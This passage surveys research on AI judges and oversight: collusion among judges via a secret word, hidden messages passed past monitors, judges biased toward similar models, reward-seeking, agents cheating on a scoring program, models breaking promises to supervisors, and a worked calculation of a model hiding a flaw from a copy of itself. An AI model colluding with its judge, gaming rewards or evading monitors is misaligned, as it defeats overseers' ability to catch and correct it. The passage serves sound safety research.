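In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations of EigenTrust, anchors worked well against mutual praise. The networks had 63 honest peers, including three anchors, and a group of malicious peers that supplied only fake files and each gave all their trust to the next member in a ring. When 40% of the peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were fakes without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Kamvar and colleagues attributed most of the remaining fakes to honest peers' mistakes. Without anchors, forming a ring greatly increased the malicious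 peers' scores.

All this assumes that the network computes the scores correctly. In the version meant for real use, peers calculate one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues estimated that a group with more than 40% of the peers could influence the calculation itself.

Malicious peers did more damage when they behaved well some of the time. In a network with 53 honest peers and 20 malicious ones, the damage was greatest when half of the malicious peers' files were genuine. At that point, 28% of downloads were fake. But the malicious peers had to supply many genuine files to keep their scores up.

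Kamvar and colleagues thought that attackers would do even better by dividing the work, with some peers acting as "spies" that earn trust and vouch for the rest. When malicious peers supplied about 500 genuine files, this strategy led to about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with 2,500 when each malicious peer supplied both genuine and fake files. But the network with spies also had twice as many malicious peers. A run with 40 malicious peers and no spies produced almost as many fake downloads, so the simulation is weak evidence that spies help.

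### A secret word shared by AI judges

Chang and colleagues tested mutual praise among AI judges in EigenBench. Its judges don't know which model wrote an answer, which ought to prevent favouritism, but a hidden signal in the answer can reveal its source. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 Mini three ordinary personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist) and then added up to five identical copies of a colluding one. They told the colluding persona to use the secret word "plebeian" in its answers and to prefer answers that contained it.

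The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The three ordinary personas' scores hardly changed, even when colluders were in the majority, but Chang and colleagues had rescaled those scores within their group before plotting them. The stable scores therefore show that collusion did little to change how the ordinary personas compared with one another, but not how much influence they lost to the colluders. For example, if their scores were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the colluders then took half of all the trust, the scores would fall to 0.20, 0.175 and 0.125, but rescaling them to add up to 1 would return them to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

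The colluding personas also didn't always follow the instruction to prefer their own group's answers. Chang and colleagues expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the personas would dominate the ranking once they became a majority. A developer could probably also make the preference more consistent by training it into a model.

One possible defence is to use people as anchors. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues distributed part of the trust in each round according to scores based on two people's judgments of the models. No model judged the people, so colluding models couldn't vote to weaken an anchor. The colluders would still get some trust from the anchors, because a good answer can contain a secret word. Their votes for one another would then multiply that trust.

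### Trust weights based on agreement

Some systems adjust each judge's weight over time according to how well it agrees with the group. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for DGrid AI, a company building a network in which some strangers' computers run language models and others score the outputs. The scores help decide how much the computers running the models earn, so a judge that reports false scores can get them overpaid or underpaid.

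The simulation used 2,000 real outputs and five evaluators, all small models that measure how closely an output matches a reference text. In each of 5,000 rounds, three evaluators scored an output from 0 to 10, and the network combined their scores into a consensus, c. The network then multiplied the weight of an evaluator that had given score s by

1 + λ × (0.5 − |s − c| / 10)

where λ controls how fast the weights change. An evaluator less than five points from the consensus gained weight and one further away lost it, within fixed limits.

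The table shows how much average payments for running the models changed when four of the five evaluators (80%) were malicious. With a perfect defence, every figure would be zero.

| Attack | Plain average | Trust-weighted average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large errors | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Scores too low | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% |
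| Scores too high | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% |

The trust weights made essentially no difference. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to a feedback loop in which the network updated the weights from a consensus that the weights had helped form. If most evaluators lie in the same direction, the consensus moves towards the lie, and an honest evaluator seems to deviate from it.

The five-point margin for gaining weight was also too wide. Even with no attack, one evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with output quality, so it tended to score better outputs lower. Its scores were still only 2.1 points from the consensus on average, close enough for it to gain weight in a typical round. When nearly all evaluators gain weight, many reach the maximum, and the weighted average becomes almost the same as an unweighted one.

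Four liars out of five evaluators is an extreme test, and no method of counting votes should be expected to pass it. Every sample of three evaluators contained at least two liars, which explains why the median did worst when they all lied in the same direction. But the feedback loop doesn't require that many liars. Tian and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the consensus, such as occasional tasks with more reliable answers.

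### Limiting influence and penalising endorsers

Resnick and Sami also used outside evidence in their influence limiter, which they designed for sites that predict how much a user will like a book or film. It tracks how each rating from other users changes the prediction. Once the user rates the item, the system can calculate whether each change made the prediction more or less accurate. For a panel of judges, the correct verdict, once someone learns it, would replace the user's rating.

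The limiter gives each judge credit equal to the total improvement it has made so far, minus any damage. On the next case, it restricts the judge's influence so that the judge can't do more damage than its credit plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The designer sets n to the number of fake identities to guard against and c to the total damage to tolerate from all of them.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so each new judge starts with an allowance of 0.01. A judge that has reduced the panel's error by a total of 0.3 can do at most 0.31 of damage on the next case. Its net damage is therefore at most 0.01, and an attacker with 100 identities can do at most 1 of net damage in total. Resnick and Sami's proof holds regardless of how many of the other raters are honest. A rater who wants to maximize their influence also does best by rating honestly.

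The system also discards some of the information from honest newcomers until they have earned credit. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any method with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from one who is guessing. With c at 1, guarding against 10,000 identities instead of 100 would roughly double the loss, and guarding against an unlimited number would mean ignoring everyone.

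A captured judge could still do serious harm under these rules, because the limiter only restricts net damage. The judge could build up credit by rating ninety-nine routine cases well, then use it to misjudge the one its captor cares about. To prevent this, the designer would have to know which cases are important and count errors on them more heavily. The limiter also measures only the immediate effect of each rating, so it doesn't penalise a rater for misleading later raters.

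Another approach is to use several measures of reputation and count only the lowest, so that inflating one of them achieves nothing. In Prost's simulations on artificial data, networks of fake identities and groups whose members praised each other lost rank under this rule unless they cheated only a little. But the rule also made honest accounts' ranks follow their quality less closely.

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose penalising those who vouch for bad actors. This would penalise Kamvar and colleagues' spies for their endorsements, even though they supply no fakes. Their system, RepuLink, keeps endorsements separate from feedback about conduct. When a participant gets negative feedback, its endorsers lose reputation, and so do their own endorsers, with the loss shrinking at each step.

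Suppose Judge B behaves badly and gets a penalty signal of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judge A gave B half of its endorsement, and the discount per step is 0.5, so A's penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If Judge C gave all of its endorsement to A, C's penalty is half of A's, or 0.1. RepuLink also rewards endorsers when the judges they endorse do well, because penalties alone would discourage people from vouching for anyone. A newcomer's starting reputation comes from its endorsers, which helps good new judges get started.

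RepuLink's penalties could make slander more effective. RepuLink bases the penalty signal on the sum of all negative feedback a participant has received, regardless of the reputations of those who gave it. An attacker with many fake identities could therefore damage the reputations of both an honest judge and the judge's endorsers. Weighting complaints by the complainers' reputations would help only if the attacker hasn't already inflated the fake identities' reputations.

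## Bias in a trusted judge and how training amplifies it

AI judges can make mistakes even when no one attacks them, because they have consistent preferences that have little to do with quality. Researchers measure each preference by changing one feature of the judge's input and keeping the rest the same.

### Position and length

Researchers test a judge for position bias by showing it the same two answers twice, with the order swapped. An unbiased judge picks the same answer both times. Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs and chose whichever answer came first on 30%, while Claude v1 chose the first answer on 75%. Two years later, Chang and colleagues found position bias in GPT-4.1 Nano.

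Position bias is fairly easy to handle. A designer can have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, as EigenBench does. If the order is random, a model also can't learn to exploit the bias in training, because nothing it writes affects whether its answer comes first.

A model controls the length of its answers, so it can learn to exploit a judge's preference for longer ones. This preference is hard to isolate because longer answers often do contain more information. Zheng and colleagues got around this by lengthening 23 answers without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told one model to be brief or wordy and had an AI judge compare its answers with a fixed set. The model's win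 rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on the instruction. They then estimated how the judge's verdicts varied with length and recalculated the win rates as if both answers were equally long, which narrowed the range to 42–52%.

### The judge's own answers and those of similar models

The best-known early study of self-preference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They had three models summarise news articles, then asked each to choose between its own summaries and others, and separately to identify its own. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The models tended to prefer their own summaries even where human raters saw little difference. When further training changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own writing, their self-preference rose and fell roughly with that ability, which suggested that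 recognition caused the preference.

Later work confirmed that judges often favour their own answers but cast doubt on the explanation. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges rated text higher than humans did when it was predictable to the judge, whether or not the judge had written it. Judges may therefore be responding to familiarity, in which case hiding the author's name won't help.

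A summary also has no single correct version, so a judge that prefers its own might be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested self-preference on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified, because their answers were better. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers.

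In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) also controlled for the possibility that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. They compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answers with how often it chose another model's. Only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant, so self-preference is real, but early studies probably overstated it.

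Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the question to models that resemble the judge, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Simple agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

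Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over a set of multiple-choice questions. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the incorrect options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance they would both be right on 64% and share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. κ would be 1 for identical models that are certain of their answers and 0 for unrelated models.

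Goel and colleagues then had AI judges mark other models' free-form answers to the same kind of question without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. A judge can produce this result without favouritism, because it has no basis for marking down a mistake it would have made itself.

In the same study, a stronger model supervised by a weaker one gained more when the two were less similar. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, so two leading models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. Panels have a similar problem when several judges share the same errors.

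### Bias in human judges

Most of these studies use human verdicts as the standard, but people have some of the same preferences. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) found that judges rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive.

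In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects human judges. People had a few minutes to decide whether a model had answered a reading question or written a program correctly. Training made the model's work more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24% for reading questions and 18% for programs. People with more time or better tools would presumably do better, but those who rate answers for AI companies often work quickly too.

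Labels that look human may also come partly from a model. In Wahi's test of code quality, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories. A strong model labelled the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Comparing an AI judge with these labels therefore mostly measures its agreement with another AI judge, as Wahi acknowledges.

### How training makes a small error grow

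A bias that barely affects a test can come to dominate a model trained on the judge's scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the process is as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, and the judge scores them all.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and often divides the result by the spread of the scores.
3. It makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
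4. The adjusted model writes the next batch, which contains slightly more of whatever the judge overrated.

Step 2 removes uniform leniency, so a judge that gives every answer 20 extra points does no harm here. But an extra half-point for only one kind of answer remains. If all the answers are about equally good, that half-point may be the main difference between their scores, and dividing by the spread makes it count as much as a large difference would. Random errors largely average out over many batches, but a consistent error pushes training in the same direction every time.

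Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for this growth and found that it matched one that evolutionary biologists already use, the Price equation. If a given answer either has a trait or lacks it, whichever version of the model wrote it, the change in the trait's frequency after one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, ω is the factor by which the update changed that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when s and ω tend to be high together. If a share p of answers have the trait, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between two averages, the average ω of answers with the trait minus the average ω of those without. For a given difference, the trait can't grow if it never appears, grows slowly while it is rare, and grows fastest when half the answers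 have it.

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a certain fault. These answers are 0.3 points worse than the rest on a ten-point scale, but the judge scores them 0.2 points higher, so it overrates them by 0.5 points. Suppose also that each batch of training raises the odds of the fault (the ratio of answers with it to answers without it) by 5%. Nothing else changes, including the judge's bias.

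| Batches | Answers with the fault | Judge's average overrating | Change in average score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 19% | 0.09 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 73% | 0.36 | +0.14 | −0.21 |
| 150 | 97% | 0.48 | +0.19 | −0.28 |

An auditor who checked the judge before training would find an average error of a hundredth of a point and would probably approve the judge. During training, the scores rise throughout even though the answers get worse, and by the end the average error is almost fifty times larger.

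Real training is messier, but there is evidence for this kind of growth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which a behaviour's odds change according to how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation's predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A version of the equation that used only measurements from before reinforcement learning also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions.

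A single preference, such as one for longer answers, can account for much of an apparent improvement. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reproduced most of the gains from training on a model of human preferences by rewarding length alone.

A trait can spread even when the judge makes no errors. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure how far the model deferred to the user, they gave it 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The reward didn't depend on whether the model followed the hint, but following hints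 had correlated with being right. A model this small is poor at arithmetic, which makes hints more useful to it, so a stronger model might learn to follow them less readily.

A corrupted label in the answer key had a similar effect in one of Wahi's prompt-rewriting systems. The system deleted correct compliance rules because deleting them improved agreement with the label.

The form of the verdict affects how quickly this happens. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to report alarming findings it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour to keep the auditor from raising too many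 false alarms.

### Models that learn what the judge rewards

In these examples, a model learns a particular habit that its judge overrates. It might instead learn to work out whatever the judge rewards and do that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from "reward-hacking", which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects the judge to notice is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

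Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the judge and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the judge rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated judge that assigns rewards) valued finishing the task over honesty, while leaders at OpenAI valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

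The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader valued finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader valued honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%.

A second experiment counts against the explanation that a late version simply absorbs any document more readily. Across 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues gave models conflicting beliefs about matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over other parties, but their choices between two other parties changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied from test to test. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the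 grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not refute the original result, because Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training.

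One possible explanation is how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

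For example, suppose 1,000 batches are divided equally among several kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind has its odds raised by 5% in each batch of that kind, while a general strategy has its odds raised by 0.5% in every batch. With ten kinds of task, the habit gets 100 useful batches and its odds grow 131-fold, about the same as the general strategy's 147-fold. With a hundred kinds, the habit gets ten useful batches and its odds grow only 1.6-fold, while the general strategy's odds still grow 147-fold.

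This assumes that what a model learns about pleasing one judge carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, uses a more detailed toy model in which reward-seeking also comes to dominate as tasks become more varied, if it transfers well between tasks and task-specific skills don't. The post presents this as a hypothesis to test. Variety should also favour careful reasoning, since that works on many tasks too. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage over doing the work well only where the judge and the designers disagree, so a more accurate judge should reduce that advantage. It wouldn't necessarily remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what an accurate judge will reward still gets full reward.

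Developers usually deal with a bad habit by training on more varied cases, so that the habit no longer earns reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work against reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker can score just as well on the new cases.

### How much correction can save

Clearer instructions can correct a biased judge only partly. Wahi rewrote a judge's scoring criteria over six rounds to match human experts, and the gains levelled off. The alternative is to correct the judge's results statistically, using its errors on a few cases with known answers.

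Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no such method can reduce the number of correct verdicts needed by more than half. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes this as a fundamental ceiling. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no stronger AI exists to judge them.

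The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the evaluator needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the correct verdicts it would need without the judge. Suppose the judged model answers 90% of questions correctly, the judge is also right 90% of the time, and an evaluator without a judge would need 1,000 correct verdicts. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting right ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and the evaluator needs 556 correct verdicts. If half of the judge's errors come from accepting wrong answers, the evaluator needs 802.

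If all of its errors are of that kind, the judge accepts every answer. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information, so the evaluator needs all 1,000. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the judged model is probably closer to this end of the range.

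## Collusion and the choice of a weaker but safer judge

A more capable judge may be more dangerous if it colludes, because it can better work out which false passes nobody will notice. This gives designers a reason to consider a weaker judge, or one from an older generation of models, even when they have a stronger one.

### How a judge and a judged model can collude

Many oversight schemes work only if the AI systems involved don't cooperate, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Collusion is usually called explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

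In explicit collusion, the judged model might hide a signal in its answer to get the judge to pass it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message in ordinary text for another to read, while an equally capable model watched for hidden messages. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 showed no such ability. All three are old models, but the trend suggests that explicit collusion gets easier as models improve.

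Tacit collusion is common in markets. After German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The programs probably learned that matching high prices was more profitable than undercutting them. They had no concept of a cartel, so this case shows that programs can coordinate without an agreement, but not that they can do so knowingly.

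Two copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating, because their shared training shapes both of their decisions. Suppose a model is deciding whether to hide a flaw in some code. It values getting the flaw through at 5 and being reported at −10, so hiding the flaw is worthwhile only if the judge is more than two-thirds likely to pass it. If the judge is an unfamiliar model that seems 50% likely to pass it, the expected value of hiding the flaw is −2.5, and the model doesn't hide it. If the judge is a copy, the model can predict the verdict by considering what it would do as the judge. If it is 95% sure that it would pass the flaw, the expected value is 4.25, and the model hides it.

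The judge can reason in a similar way. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Others reject this argument, but the problem arises if a model acts on it, even if the argument is wrong.

Similarity doesn't create bad aims, and an honest model would correctly expect its copy to report the flaw. A copy is therefore a trustworthy judge mainly when the model it judges is also trustworthy, which is when oversight matters least. Copies also can't predict each other perfectly, because a model told to look for faults may behave differently from one told to write code.

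For collusion to work, the judge also has to collude consistently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a judge that reports a certain bad behaviour only half the time is probably good enough to train the model out of it, or to expose the model after release. The chance that such a judge would leave ten bad actions in a row unreported is less than one in a thousand.

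### Judges too limited to collude

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider judges fairly low-risk, because a judge that only evaluates outputs has few ways to affect the world. The main remaining danger is that it won't report a misaligned model, meaning one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Their simplest solution is to use a judge that can't collude. Developers would test its strategic reasoning and its situational awareness, which includes whether it understands that it is an AI serving as a judge. A model that does badly on both would struggle to work out when it could give a false pass without being caught.

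Choosing a weaker but safer judge becomes harder as the judged models improve. A judge must be capable enough to recognise bad conduct but not capable enough to collude over it, and at some point no model may meet both conditions. A low test score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have failed to draw out an ability the model has.

The choice between a weak judge and a strong one depends on what the designer most wants to prevent. Suppose the weak judge catches 60% of bad actions when honest and has a 1% chance of being a colluder. The strong judge catches 90% when honest but has a 20% chance of being a colluder. Suppose also that a colluder passes everything and that an honest judge's misses are independent.

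| Judge | Chance of catching a single bad action | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 59% | 98% |
| Strong | 72% | 80% |

The strong judge is better against a single disastrous action, even if it is much more likely to collude. If the misconduct is repeated, the weak judge is better, because a colluding judge will never catch any of it, while an honest judge that misses a lot will usually catch something eventually.

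The weak judge's advantage depends on its misses being independent. If it always overlooks the same kind of flaw, a model that knows this can use that kind every time without being caught. The chance of collusion is also hard to estimate, because a colluding judge and an honest one can have identical records. A designer who thinks the strong judge is 40% likely to collude should prefer the weak one even for a single action, because the strong judge would then have only a 54% chance of catching a flaw.

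### Using each generation to judge the next

Shah and colleagues also discuss bootstrapping, in which developers use one generation of AI, which they have already aligned, to judge the next. The judge is only one generation behind, so it should understand most of what the new model does. If the alignment succeeded, the judge should also try its best.

Bootstrapping works less well if the developers have only contained the previous model and not aligned it, because containment is specific to a job. Restricting a coding model's access to important systems may prevent it from doing harm as a programmer, but it doesn't make the model honest as a judge.

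Using a weaker but safer judge also relies on AI progress being fairly continuous. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general ability without a comparable jump in computing power or research effort. They allow that progress may become very fast, since the judge's task depends on the gap in ability between generations rather than the time between them. But if one generation is far more capable than the last, a judge from the older generation may be honest and still miss most of what is wrong.

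Even small risks add up over a long chain. Call a generation sound if it is honest and capable enough to judge the next one. If each handover preserves soundness with probability 0.95, and the failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the probability that ten handovers all succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

After fourteen handovers, the chance that all of them have succeeded is below one half. For a 95% chance that ten handovers all succeed, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

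The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of a sound judge after ten handovers |
|---|---|
| Each handover succeeds with probability 0.95 | 60% |
| The gap grows, and the probability falls by 0.01 each time, from 0.95 to 0.86 | 37% |
| A single flaw, with a 5% chance of existing, would ruin every handover, and nothing else can go wrong | 95% |
| Each handover succeeds with probability 0.95, but developers have a 50% chance per generation of repairing an unsound line | 91% |

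Repair makes a big difference, even if it works only half the time. But an unsound judge can't be relied on to notice that the chain needs repair, so evidence of the problem has to come from outside the chain, for example from people or from cases with known answers.

An inherited flaw is particularly hard to notice. Suppose the first judge accepts a certain kind of misleading answer. It rewards the second generation for such answers, and the second generation then judges the third by similar standards. Yue and Vance saw one step of this process when a strict judge taught a model to stop answering questions it could answer. If each judge learned its standards from the one before, ten approvals in a row could all repeat one mistake, which would make them weaker evidence than they might seem. The chain also doesn't test whether the first judge was sound.

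### What a strong model learns from a weak judge

Another approach is to accept a weak judge's errors and try to train a strong model that doesn't copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the standard experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people:

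1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the "student", on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak judge's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak judge's accuracy)

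If the weak judge is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that is only as accurate as its judge has a PGR of 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the weaker model's labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

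The results were much worse for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the most relevant to choosing a judge, because a reward model is a judge.

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, using two models sized between the weakest and the strongest. It helped considerably with chess puzzles, only a little with language tasks, and not at all with reward modelling. These results are a reason to doubt that a chain of judges would pass on good judgment, though the researchers described the language and reward-modelling tests as preliminary.

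Students copied some of their judge's mistakes, but not all. Where the gap in ability was large, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they copied more mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might copy human mistakes more readily, because they will have learned a lot about how people think, while the large models in the experiment had less opportunity to learn how small models go wrong.

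Later theory helps explain why a student can do better than its judge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simple case in which teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, so the student has no advantage in ability. With a limited number of labels, the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly, and it can fail to copy some of the teacher's errors. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' observation that unlimited labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, which means that more verdicts from a flawed judge can make the student worse.

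Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student must already have learned a lot before the weak judge starts teaching it. In their analysis, the student improves at first, then levels off at a limit set by the judge's bias, so a stronger student can't simply learn to avoid the judge's consistent errors.

### Choosing a weak judge by what the student copies

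The most accurate weak judge may not be the best teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for students that learn linearly, with accuracy measured by average squared error. Such a student copies only the judge's errors that fit the patterns the student can represent.

Suppose Judge P has an average squared error of 9, of which the student would copy 1 and filter out 8. Judge Q has an error of only 5, but the student would copy 4 of it. If the student could otherwise learn the task perfectly, its error would be 1 after learning from P and 4 after learning from Q. A designer who compared the judges' accuracy would choose Q and get the worse student. Li and Cai showed that when judges are weighted by their own errors, they can add arbitrarily many times as much error as they would under the best weighting.

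More unlabelled cases don't solve this. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the judges' verdicts and the resulting students are identical, but the correct answers differ. In one, the best student gives the first judge 5/8 of the weight and the second 3/8. In the other, the weights are reversed. The designer can't tell the two situations apart without correct answers, but needs relatively few of them, because they only have to decide between the candidate students.

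Language models don't learn linearly, so the exact results don't apply to them, but the practical lesson probably does. If a judge is mainly used to train a model, designers should train small trial students with each candidate judge and compare the students on cases with known answers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model predicts which questions it can already answer and uses the weak judge's labels only for the others. This method improved results in all of the paper's experiments, but it lets the judged model decide when to ignore its judge, which would be risky if the model were dishonest.

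The highest score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The weak judge had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student had 4 billion.

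The agents reached this result by submitting predictions to a program that compared them with the correct answers and returned a PGR score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in their technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that the agents could do this as often as they liked. People supervising a model that is better than any available judge wouldn't have the correct answers.

Results on other tasks are a better test of the methods. Anthropic found that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on coding. The company also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues report that this method had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the trial provides little evidence about the one that scored 0.97. They suspect that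 the signal they got from the larger model was too weak.

Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without using the weak judge. Anthropic disqualified these entries, which it could detect because its researchers still understood the agents' methods.

None of these results shows that weak judges can supervise a model that tries to mislead them. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) discusses a possible failure, weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves as its judge expects where the judge can see and misbehaves elsewhere. A high PGR wouldn't rule this out unless the test included conduct that the judge couldn't evaluate. Shah and colleagues expect more from debate than from weak-to-strong training, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee what a strong model will learn from flawed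 verdicts.

### Oversight of a model that resists it

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker AI overseers, called Guards, against stronger models trying to defeat them, called Houdinis. Models played four games, and the researchers rated each model separately in each role.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The probability that the Guard wins is

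p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings in that game. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A lead of 400 points there means that people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

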